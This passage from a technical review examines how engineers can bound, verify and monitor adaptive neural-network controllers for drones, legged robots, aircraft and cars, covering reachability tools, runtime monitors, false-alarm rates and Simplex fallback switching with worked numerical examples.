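Here x describes the drone's motion, φ is a set of features that a neural network computes from x, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. The network learns the features before flight and then stays fixed. In flight, only â, the estimate of a, changes:

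â' = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

The first term is leakage, which pulls the estimate â towards zero. The second corrects the estimate using the difference between the predicted force φâ and the measured force y. The third responds to the tracking error s, as in model reference adaptive control. P and R set how strongly the estimate reacts.

The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s. In a wind tunnel at 12.1 m/s, the drone's position error was 9.4 cm rms, compared with 22.7 cm under an L1 adaptive controller and 23.9 cm under one with ordinary integral action. A method that estimates the missing force directly, without learned features, came close at 10.7 cm. The learned features helped more in lighter winds, where the error with them was lower than that method's by a third or more.

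O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the highest value over time of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖a'‖)

where d is the part of the force that the features cannot represent, ε is the measurement noise, a' is how fast the wind's coefficients change, and C₁ to C₃ are constants. The proof needs no persistent excitation, but a safety case needs a number for every term. The hardest is d, because the training data stop at half the highest test wind. The theorem also assumes that the drone produces the commanded force at once, while computing and communication alone took 15 to 30 milliseconds.

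Bounding the coefficients is easier because the force is proportional to them. If every feature stays between −1 and 1 and every coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5 newtons, the correction along any axis cannot exceed 6 newtons, about a quarter of the drone's weight. The published adaptation law has leakage but no hard limit on the coefficients, so engineers would have to add projection to enforce these bounds. The resulting box of allowed coefficients has 4,096 corners, which a computer can check one by one.

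The number of corners soon becomes unmanageable in larger designs. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adapts 100 numbers, about 1 per cent of the weights in a network that predicts a quadrotor's motion. A box in 100 dimensions has about 10^30 corners. When the quadrotor carried 35 per cent extra mass, adaptation reduced tracking errors by 2 to 26 per cent, depending on the path and the measure. A conventional inner controller also helped keep these flights stable, so they do not show how the adapted network would perform alone.

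### A small vector estimated from recent motion

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) leaves every weight fixed and adapts one of the controller's inputs. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation, where the friction, payload and other conditions are known. One network compresses 17 numbers describing these conditions into an 8-number vector z, and a second network, the base policy, computes the joint positions from z and the robot's state.

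The real robot cannot measure friction directly, so a third network estimates z from the last half-second of motion and commands, a total of 2,100 numbers. It updates the estimate 10 times a second, while the base policy runs 100 times a second.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5 per cent of its test runs with this adaptation and in 52.1 per cent without it. A fixed policy trained to cope with the same variety of conditions is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded in 62.4 per cent. On real hardware, the adapting robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of its runs. In one run, two components of z changed when the robot's feet began to slip, and they stayed changed after it recovered its gait.

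Engineers can bound z with a range limiter between the two networks. The ranges used in training, such as a payload of 0 to 6 kg, determine which values of z the base policy has learned to handle. But a value inside the limits can still be wrong for the ground under the robot. Indirect adaptive control has the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues rely on trials instead of a stability proof.

The limits are easier to justify when the estimate has a physical meaning. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network uses past motion and motor commands to estimate disturbances as three forces and three turning moments. Engineers can compare limits on these numbers with wind data and payload weights, which they cannot do for the eight components of z.

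### Hidden states and context windows

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses at the next. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained a recurrent policy with 2,084 fixed weights and a hidden state of 16 numbers. The policy flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. On one small drone, its error on a fast figure-eight was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy trained specifically for that drone.

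The hidden state also adapts to misleading inputs. Some of the drones oscillated slowly up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the policy relies too heavily on velocity to identify which drone it is flying.

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, takes as input a window of past steps called its context. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used one in *LocoFormer* to control legged and wheeled robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs within 2 to 3 seconds. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked stably on its third, because the context still contained a record of its earlier falls.

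This memory is much larger than RAPTOR's. A version with six layers and segments of 128 steps can draw on up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. In operation, each layer stores data from the latest 255 steps. If each layer stored two lists of 256 numbers per step, the memory would hold nearly 800,000 numbers.

*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes robot arms that adjust to recent observations and actions without any weight update. It warns that this mechanism can degenerate into copying recent actions, which fails when the recent history is ambiguous or unusual. *REFLEX* (2026) runs a recurrent policy on a quadrotor's flight controller to recover from collisions. The policy does not use estimates of position, velocity, heading or altitude as inputs, because a collision can corrupt them. This also means a safety case has to address fewer ways for bad data to reach the hidden state.

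*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) criticises history-based adaptation for learning correlations between past motion and hidden conditions without learning to predict how the robot will move. A correlation that held in training may fail in new conditions, and no range limit on the hidden state would reveal the failure.

The remaining option is to update all the weights. O'Connell and colleagues warn that this can produce unpredictable outputs and make the control loop unstable. NASA flew a controller with an online neural network from 2006 to 2008. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the concerns the project raised.

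| What changes in operation | Example | What engineers have to bound | Stability proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients on fixed features | Neural-Fly | 12 numbers | Yes, with an error that depends on the noise, the wind and the features |
| Estimated vector | RMA | 8 numbers | None given |
| Hidden state | RAPTOR | 16 numbers | None given, but methods exist for some recurrent networks |
| Context window | LocoFormer | Possibly hundreds of thousands of numbers | None given |
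| All weights | A network with 10,000 weights | 10,000 numbers | Only under restrictive assumptions |

### Limiting the function instead of the weights

Limiting a network's weights does little to limit what the network does. For example, a small network might have one input, two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and one output. Its neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If every weight lies between −0.5 and 0.5, an input of 1 can produce at most 0.5 in each neuron of the first layer, 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4 in each neuron of the second, and 16 × 0.5 × 4 = 32 at the output. The gain can therefore be anything from −32 to 32. Tighter limits would shrink this range, but it would still include zero and gains of the wrong sign.

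Large changes in the weights can also be harmless. If two neurons in a layer swap all their weights, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 16 neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion equivalent ways, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave.

The alternative is to limit the function that the network computes. Take the plant x' = ax + u from earlier, with a between −1 and 2, for which every gain from 3 to 8 is safe. The controller could apply

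u = −5.5x + n

where n is the network's output and the software clips n to between −2.5|x| and 2.5|x|. The command then always equals −kx for some k between 3 and 8. The earlier Lyapunov proof covers every such k, however it changes, so it holds for any weights and any hidden state, even for a network that has learned nothing. It still assumes exact measurements and no delay.

When a network has several inputs, engineers can limit how strongly it amplifies a change in them. If no layer of a ReLU network can amplify a change by more than a factor of 1.2, three layers cannot amplify it by more than a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.7. O'Connell and colleagues impose a limit of this kind through spectral normalisation when they train their features.

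### Kurd's bounded network and the aero-engine

Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin at the University of York built a safety argument on limits of this kind before most of these controllers existed. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe the result, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*. SCANN combines a neural network with fuzzy rules, which divide the inputs into overlapping ranges. Engineers analyse the hazards and derive bounds on the output before operation, and the network can then learn only within those bounds.

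A rule might require a fuel flow of 0.8 to 1.0 kg/s when the compressor runs at 80 to 90 per cent of full speed. The network may learn any curve inside that band. To argue that the controller is safe, developers have to show that the band is right, that the software enforces it, and that the output does not jump. They do not have to predict which curve the network will learn.

The method becomes laborious as inputs are added, and Kurd and colleagues call it impractical for controllers with several inputs. If each input is divided into five ranges, a controller with one input needs 5 rules and a controller with six needs 15,625. The bounds on different controllers also depend on one another, because the fuel flow, the inlet vanes and the exhaust nozzle all act on the same engine.

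Fixed bounds can also become wrong. Jet engines need a margin against surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. In the York example, the normal margin is 6.6 per cent, but a margin of 1 per cent might be acceptable when an aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A controller fixed at the normal margin would withhold that thrust, while one fixed at 1 per cent would run the engine too close to surge on every flight.

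Kurd and colleagues therefore propose software that assesses current and predicted risks in flight and then sets new bounds. They acknowledge that a sudden change of bounds could make the controller's output jump, and that a plan could be out of date before the software carries it out. The proposal also moves the problem from the controller to the software that sets its bounds, which now needs its own safety case. A simpler design might be enough. The framework covers conditions that are unexpected but foreseeable, such as overheated turbine blades, so engineers could prepare and verify a set of bounds for each one in advance.

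### Checking a whole region at once

Neural-network verification tools calculate a range that is certain to contain the network's output for every input in a given region. Engineers can apply them to an adapting controller by treating the adaptation vector as another input. In RMA, the base policy is a fixed function of 50 numbers: 30 for the robot's state, 12 for the previous action and 8 for the adaptation vector, z. If a limiter keeps z in a box, one calculation over that box covers every estimate the adaptation network could produce, whatever the values of its 2,100 inputs.

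The calculated range is usually wider than the true one. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons that compute max(0, 1 + z) and max(0, 1 − z), and its output is their sum. For any z between −1 and 1, the output is exactly 2. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, gives a range of 0 to 2 for each neuron and 0 to 4 for the sum, because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same z.

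Splitting the box helps. The same method gives a range of 1 to 3 both for z between −1 and 0 and for z between 0 and 1. But halving every side of an 8-dimensional box produces 256 smaller boxes, and halving the range of each of the RMA policy's 50 inputs produces about 10^15. Better methods track how neurons depend on each other, which reduces the need for splitting but takes more computation.

A safety claim usually concerns what the plant does over time, so the tools also calculate reachable sets, the states that the plant could be in after each step. Errors accumulate from one step to the next. Suppose x(next) = x + u and the controller applies u = −0.5x, so that x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and a method that tracks the ranges of x and u separately puts the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, or a tenth of a second at 100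 steps a second, its upper limit for x is 58, although the true limit is 0.001.

Practical tools are far better than this, but they run into the same difficulty. *POLAR-Express* (2023) compared several on a simulated quadrotor, the most complicated of its examples. One ran for almost five hours and failed during the first control step. Another failed after one step, a third after three, and a fourth after 25, when its reachable set exploded. A fifth tool, CORA, had a soundness problem, meaning its sets did not reliably contain every possible state. A safety case that uses such a tool therefore also needs evidence about the tool.

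These comparisons date quickly. The field holds a yearly competition, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest one. The networks verified there are typically feedforward, with no hidden state. For a recurrent controller, the tool has to track the hidden state together with the plant. One way is to unroll the network into a separate copy for each time step. Eschmann and colleagues trained RAPTOR on sequences of 500 steps, or 5 seconds, but flew it for several minutes. At that rate, unrolling three minutes of flight would take 18,000 copies.

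*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents a method that can calculate reachable sets exactly without unrolling. It can also work backwards from an unsafe state to the starting states that lead to it. Exact calculation needs more computation when a ReLU neuron's input could be positive or negative, because the method has to keep both cases. Sixteen such neurons over ten steps give up to 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48. The user can therefore cap the number of neurons treated exactly, and the method approximates the rest.

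The method assumes that the hidden state starts at zero. RAPTOR meets this assumption because the software resets the hidden state to zero whenever the policy takes over. But the method also models the plant as a recurrent network, so the safety case has to bound the difference between that network and the real aircraft.

A Lyapunov function avoids the growth over time because it covers all future steps at once. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) extends an automated search for such functions to recurrent networks. The proof treats the hidden state as part of the system's state, so the adaptation needs no separate proof. The proof does need a model of the plant, and that model has to include the variation the controller is meant to adapt to.

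Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues are more pessimistic in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). They write that formal methods can handle only a limited number of either neurons or varying inputs, and they recommend statistical guarantees instead. Their objection is most convincing for large networks such as LocoFormer's. For a policy with only 2,084 weights, the number of varying inputs and the length of the flight are likely to limit formal methods more than the network's size does.

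Even a perfect tool could report that RMA's base policy is unsafe, because a check over the whole box includes estimates that don't match the ground, such as the z for dry concrete on an oily floor. As with the gains from 3 to 8, a policy that was safe at every setting would not need to adapt, and the drop to 52.1 per cent without the adaptation network suggests that RMA's policy does need to. A more realistic claim would be that the policy is safe as long as z is within a stated amount of its correct value. The verification would then cover smaller boxes, but the safety case would need evidence that the estimation error stays within that amount, including in the first half-second after the ground changes.

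### Is a policy with frozen weights adaptive?

A developer might answer that none of this is necessary for a policy like RAPTOR, because its weights never change. Engineers can store the network as a fixed file, verify it and show that learning is switched off. A rule restricting weight updates in service would not apply to it.

However, the hidden state holds the kind of information that an adaptive controller stores in its parameters. Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 hidden numbers. It explained 95 per cent of the variation between drones, although nobody had trained the policy to estimate that ratio. This fit shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the policy uses it. The flights suggest that the policy does use it, since a drone with a tool resting on top soon returned to its target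 altitude.

The frozen-weights argument would also exempt controllers that everyone calls adaptive. A program for model reference adaptive control is a fixed file, and its rule k' = γex never changes, but the gain k that the rule updates is a number in memory, just like the hidden state. The plant behaves the same whether engineers call that number a weight, a parameter or a state.

The York definition of an adaptive system gives a less clear answer. Alexander and colleagues call a system adaptive if engineers cannot predict its behaviour from the initial design, the condition of the hardware, and "the current (and recent) inputs". RMA's estimate depends on half a second of data, which is surely recent. LocoFormer can draw on 18 seconds, and RAPTOR's hidden state can depend on everything since the policy took over. Whether LocoFormer and RAPTOR count as adaptive therefore depends on how far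 back "recent" extends, which the definition does not specify.

In an adaptive controller, memory changes how strongly the controller responds to new errors. Memory alone should not make a controller adaptive, because every PI controller would then qualify. A PI controller's memory only adds to the command, so its response to a new error of 1 is the same whatever happened before. Engineers can test a policy for adaptation by giving two copies different histories, applying the same small change in the measurement to both, and comparing how far their commands move. If the responses differ, the safety case has to cover the hidden states the policy can reach, even though its weights are frozen.

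With frozen weights, engineers can replay a recorded flight and reproduce every command, and a reset returns the policy to a known state. But a reset erases what the policy has learned about the aircraft. Eschmann and colleagues switched RAPTOR on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s with an empty hidden state, and it recovered. A drone with a heavy load or a damaged rotor may have less time to relearn, so a safety case that relies on resets needs evidence from those conditions too.

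## Monitoring the adaptation in operation

The limits and proofs described so far rest on assumptions that can fail in service, such as a maximum delay or a maximum amount of damage. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. A safety case can then include the claim that the system will detect a failed assumption in time to switch to a fallback controller or respond in some other way.

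### What a monitor can check

| What the monitor checks | Quantity it computes | Typical alarm rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters against their range | The value the adaptation law requests, before projection | The request stays outside Θ for several seconds | A wrong value inside the range |
| Convergence | How fast the parameters change, or how well they fit recent data | The measure has not dropped below a limit within a set time | Slow drift, and parameters that settle on wrong values |
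| Inputs unlike those seen before | Distance from data recorded before operation | The distance exceeds a limit | Damage that leaves the inputs looking normal |
| Prediction error | Difference between the predicted and measured response | The error exceeds a limit for several updates | Faults that the adaptation has already learned to predict |
| Assumptions of the safety case | The assumed quantities, or their combined effect | A measurement contradicts an assumption | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

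In the earlier example of parameter drift, sensor noise increased the gain by only 0.025 per second, so a convergence monitor with a limit of 0.1 per second would not have raised an alarm as the loop became unstable.

Rushby suggests that monitors of the safety case's assumptions should trigger the switch to adaptive control. Engineers can then argue that the aircraft switches only in exceptional circumstances. The strength of that argument depends on how precisely the case states its assumptions.

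The cruise control shows how such a monitor could work. The car cannot measure b (its response to the throttle) and the slope separately, but it can check their combined effect. Each second, the monitor calculates the range of errors that the assumptions allow:

(1 − bK) · e + d, for b from 0.04 to 0.1 and d from −0.9 to 0.9

Suppose someone has fitted a stronger engine, so that b is really 0.12, and the gain K is 19. On a level road, an error of 2 km/h becomes −2.56 km/h. The allowed range is −2.7 to 1.38, so the monitor raises no alarm. A second later the error is 3.28 km/h, just above the new upper limit of 3.20, so the alarm sounds well before the error reaches the 9 km/h limit.

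Every step that passes this check also satisfies the bound used in the original proof. The car's speed error therefore stays within 9 km/h as long as the monitor raises no alarm, even if an assumption has already failed. But a large enough change could push the error past 9 km/h in the same second that it triggers the alarm.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, recommend monitoring the claims of the safety case, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was calculating the right pump commands but could not transmit them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level,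 but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

### Confidence in the network's output

NASA researchers developed a monitor for the neural network in an experimental F-15 flight controller. The network learns a correction when the aircraft does not respond as expected. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann calculate an interval around this correction that should contain the true value with 95 per cent probability. The calculation uses the network's weights and the history of its training data, and assumes normally distributed errors.

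For a network whose output is a weighted sum of signals φ, the usual Bayesian formula for such an interval is

output ± 1.96 √(φᵀΣφ + σ²)

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights and σ is the size of the noise. Suppose there is one weight, which multiplies a signal of 3 and has an uncertainty of 0.1, and σ is 0.2. The interval is then ±0.71. If further learning cuts the weight's uncertainty to 0.02, the interval narrows to ±0.41.

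Gupta and Schumann simulated one normal flight and two in which a control surface jammed. The interval was much wider after the failures. In the worse case, which was already close to the limit of stability, the network's output also oscillated widely. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a failure of the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the F-15's wings. The interval widened sharply after the failure and narrowed again as the network learned from further pilot commands.

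An alarm rule for this measure would set a maximum width, perhaps with a time limit for the interval to narrow again. The main weakness is that a narrow interval shows only that the network fits its data. If a sensor has a constant error, the network can learn the wrong correction and still produce a narrow interval.

### Inputs unlike those seen before

A team at West Virginia University monitored the data entering a different network in the F-15 project. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, used support vector data description, which draws a boundary around examples of normal operation and needs no examples of failure. It accepts a new data point z if

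1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

The xᵢ are the recorded points, and the αᵢ are weights that the method computes, most of them zero. K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²) measures how similar two points are. If the only recorded points are 0 and 2, and s = 2, the limit R² is 0.32. A new reading of 1 scores 0.13 and passes, while a reading of 3 scores 0.80 and triggers an alarm.

The team trained the detector on 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. They then simulated a tail surface stuck at 3 degrees and, separately, the loss of half the right aileron, with each failure starting five seconds into a run. The novelty scores peaked after each failure and were higher for the lost aileron, which put many points well outside the boundary.

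The tests do not show how often the detector would raise false alarms in ordinary flight. Forty seconds of data cover few speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres, so the detector would also treat many harmless conditions as new. Engineers can reduce false alarms by moving the boundary outwards, but the detector then catches fewer real failures.

*Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005) made the method fast enough for real-time use by cutting its computation from the order of n³ to n^(3/2) log n for n data points. It also added a "validity index" for each network output, which flags poor fits where data are sparse or learning is incomplete. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* uses the duration and degree of novelty to separate brief disturbances from failures. Requiring novelty to last for some time before raising an alarm reduces false alarms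 but also delays alarms for real failures.

### Checking a safety certificate ahead of the plant

Some monitors verify part of a proof while the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for a barrier function B, a type of safety certificate that is negative at every unsafe state and at least zero at every permitted starting state. A further condition limits how B can change as the plant moves, so that the plant cannot cross into the negative region. In the car, B = 81 − e² would be negative whenever the error e exceeded 9 km/h in either direction. The paper uses a neural network to compute B, so the certificate may be wrong.

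Verifying the certificate B everywhere takes a lot of computation. With 100 grid points for each of six state variables, the whole space has 10^12 points, while a single path needs only about 100. At each step, the monitor therefore calculates a region that contains every state the plant could reach within a chosen time. If that region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's condition on the part of the boundary B = 0 that lies inside the region, and raises an alarm if the condition fails there.

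The monitor needs a model of the plant and limits on the commands, but no access to the controller's internal settings. This suits a controller that keeps changing, although Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor with a pre-trained controller. To guarantee a warning time of h seconds with a measurement every ε seconds, the monitor must check 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish each check within ε seconds.

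The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with a measurement every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verification tool proved two small certificate networks safe in 50 and 253 seconds. It timed out after two hours on an eight-layer network and found a 16-layer one unsafe. The monitor checked each network on 323 simulated approaches and raised no alarms for the two networks proved safe. For the 16-layer network, it found violations in 5 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. Reported violations for the eight-layer network also rose steeply, although its published counts do not add up to 323 at the longer horizons.

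The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the guarantee requires every check to finish within 100 milliseconds. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary. A violation doesn't mean the satellite was about to leave its safe region, because the region checked includes states it might never reach.

### Missed and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, whether a prediction error exceeds a limit. In normal operation the error is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours raises the mean to 6.

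| Alarm limit | Chance of missing the fault in one check | False alarms per hour | False alarms per real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 5.7 | 570,000 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.05 | 5,200 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.0002 | 18 |

With a limit of 5, each check has about a 3 in 10 million chance of raising a false alarm. The monitor makes 18 billion checks for each real fault, so almost every alarm is false.

The monitor has more chances to detect a fault that lasts. With a limit of 6, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and those ten checks take a fifth of a second. This assumes that the noise in each check is independent. A gust that lasts half a second affects 25 checks together, so it can cause repeated false alarms or hide a fault for that whole time. Engineers therefore need recordings of real disturbances to set the limit and the duration rule.

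### The alarm on American Airlines Flight 903

A false alarm can do the most harm in an emergency, when measurements are least like those of normal operation. On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolled steeply left and right, and lost more than 3,000 feet. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that if the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, the cockpit display computers treated their data as possibly unreliable, reset themselves and ran a test.

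The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The captain said the main displays disappeared for two to three seconds. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest."

The pilots still had working standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude, although Rushby writes in his short account that they lost all their instruments. The false alarm did not cause the upset. The NTSB (1997) found that the probable cause was the crew letting the airspeed fall too low and recovering poorly from the stall.

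Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as its designers specified. The mistake was to treat a fast roll as a sign of bad data. They doubt that a better plausibility check was possible with the information available. They suggest design changes instead, including checksums, which are extra digits that reveal whether data changed in transmission, whether or not the values look plausible.

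Liu and colleagues propose using their novelty detector to decide which unusual data may reach an adaptive aircraft's learning network. But an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing also produces unusual data. If the detector cannot distinguish damage from a faulty sensor, it may stop the network from learning just when the aircraft needs to adapt.

### How adaptation can hide a fault

An adaptive controller can also make a fault harder to detect by compensating for it. Suppose b starts at 0.1 and a worn part in the car reduces it by 0.001 a day. Holding the set speed on a level road takes 40 per cent throttle at first. The adaptive controller keeps its gain at 1/b, up to the limit of 19, and still removes each error in one second.

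| Day | b | Adapted gain | Throttle needed | Error left after one second | Error left with a fixed gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.07 | 14.3 | 57% | 0% | 30% |
| 47 | 0.053 | 18.9 | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 19 | 100% | 24% | 60% |

With a fixed gain, the driver or a monitor could notice the car responding more slowly within a few weeks, but with adaptation the speed error looks normal for 47 days and only slightly worse after that. On day 60 there is no throttle left, so the car slows down on the next hill whatever the gain.

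The monitor therefore has to track how much the controller is compensating as well as the error. An alarm set at a gain of 15 would sound on day 34. The safety case already assumes that the car has 22.5 points of throttle left, and an alarm set to sound below that level would do so on day 49. The fault is still growing, so the monitor could also use the trend to estimate when the throttle will run out.

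The F-15 simulations show the same effect. The measures that Liu and colleagues used to track the network's convergence jumped when the tail surface jammed, but returned almost to zero within about 50 updates, or 2.5 seconds, although the surface was still jammed. A monitor that cleared its alarm at that point would have indicated a repair when the network had only compensated for the fault. In Gupta and Schumann's runs, by contrast, the size of the network's correction revealed the compensation, because the damaged aircraft needed a much larger correction.

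High effort can occur without a fault. A heavy trailer also reduces b to 0.04, so the gain alarm would sound on every towing trip unless the monitor accounted for the trailer. For an aircraft, the expected effort depends on speed, altitude and load, and engineers have to measure its normal range in each condition.

### Monitors that may be perfect

Engineers can make an unusually strong claim about a simple monitor by giving a probability that it will never fail, however long it operates. Littlewood and Rushby call a component that never fails "perfect", and call it "possibly perfect" if engineers can only give a probability that it is perfect. As Rushby explains, a component with 0.999 reliability fails about once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), whereas a 0.999 probability of perfection means that about one in 1,000 similarly engineered components will ever fail.

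Engineers usually cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two components to find the probability that both fail. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is so difficult that both components fail on it, and neither fails on any other. The pair then has a reliability of 0.999, the same as each component alone.

If a backup is possibly perfect, the chance that the main component fails can be multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect. For example, the backup might be picked at random from 1,000, of which 999 are perfect and the other, in the worst case, fails whenever the main component does. If the main component fails on one demand in 1,000, the chance that the pair fails on a given demand is at most one in a million, which is a reliability of at least 0.999999.

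The condition is that, once both probabilities are known, the backup's imperfection has no bearing on whether the main component fails on a particular demand. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this holds because perfection is a property of the whole design, not of one demand. In practice, however, assessors do not know the probabilities exactly, and one misunderstanding of the requirements could undermine both components. They therefore add a term C for common causes:

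probability of failure ≤ C + P_A × P_B

P_A is the probability that the main component fails on a demand, and P_B is the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10^−5 for C, the common-cause term, based on limits that British nuclear assessors use. With 0.001 for both P_A and P_B, the bound is 1.1 × 10^−5, most of which comes from C, so the pair's reliability is about 0.999989.

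This formula is for a pair in which either component can make the system safe, such as two systems that can each shut down a nuclear reactor. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight. Its monitor has to trigger a mode change, which can be dangerous if the conventional controller was working properly. Leaving aside faults in shared parts such as sensors, the two kinds of error have different rates:

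missed failures per hour ≤ F_A × P_missed

false alarms per hour ≤ F_false × P_false

If the controller's failure rate, F_A, is one in 10,000 hours and the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, P_missed, is 0.001, the system misses one failure in 10 million hours. The controller's reliability does not reduce false alarms. If an imperfect monitor would raise one false alarm every hour (F_false), the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, P_false, must be one in 10 million to achieve the same rate. The monitor's perfection therefore becomes the dominant factor when the monitor can change the mode.

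Littlewood and Rushby give a P_false of one in a million as an example of the strong claim needed when false alarms have serious consequences. If tests support an F_false of about 0.001 per hour, the weaker claim of a P_false of about 0.001 gives the same false-alarm rate. A single failure in those tests would disprove the claim of perfection, and the engineers would have to replace the monitor.

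Perfection here means only that the monitor implements its rule correctly. The monitor on Flight 903 could have been perfect in this sense. In the earlier example, a perfect monitor with an alarm limit of 6 would still raise 18 false alarms for every real fault. How well the rule identifies the real event varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability.

Bensalem and colleagues think a machine-learning model is unlikely to be even possibly perfect, because its failures are too easy to find. The same objection would apply to a monitor that relies on a learned boundary or confidence interval. A check like the one for the cruise control needs only a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can verify completely, so it is a better candidate for triggering a mode change. Learned monitors can warn the crew or record data for maintenance, where a false alarm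 does less harm.

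## Fallback controllers and action filters

A monitor's alarm prevents an accident only if the system has a safe response to it. The system can switch to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified, or it can check each command and correct unsafe ones before they reach the plant. In both designs, the safety argument depends on the parts around the learned controller rather than on the controller itself.

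### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex dates from the 1990s, when researchers wanted to upgrade control software safely while it was running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The learned controller, which nobody has fully verified, computes a command.
2. A verified fallback controller computes its own command from the same measurements.
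3. A monitor checks whether the plant is about to leave the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.
4. A switch passes on the learned controller's command unless the monitor raises an alarm, in which case the plant receives the fallback's command.

A state can be harmless and still be unrecoverable. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable set, while braking can still prevent a collision.

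*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do the learned controller's job. A delivery robot's fallback can just stop the robot, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback might fly in a safe circle.

### When to switch

Take the plant x' = 2x + u, the least stable case from the earlier example, and suppose the actuator can deliver only commands between −10 and 10. At x = 5, the deviation grows at 10 per second without control, and the strongest opposing command exactly cancels this growth. Beyond 5, the deviation grows whatever the controller does. The recoverable set is therefore |x| < 5. The fallback controller u = −4x, clipped to the actuator's range, returns any state in this set to zero.

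A monitor that takes t seconds to react has to allow for the worst command during that time. If the learned controller commands +10 throughout, a state that starts at x₀ reaches

x(t) = (x₀ + 5)e^(2t) − 5

This stays below 5 only if x₀ is below 10e^(−2t) − 5. A monitor with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds must therefore switch before x reaches 4.05, and one that takes 0.2 seconds must switch before x reaches 1.70. If the reaction takes longer than about 0.35 seconds, the plant could escape even from x = 0, and no threshold is safe.

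| True coefficient of x | Recovery ends at | Switch by, with a 0.05 s reaction | Switch by, with a 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4.05 | 1.70 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 3.06 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.59 | No safe threshold |

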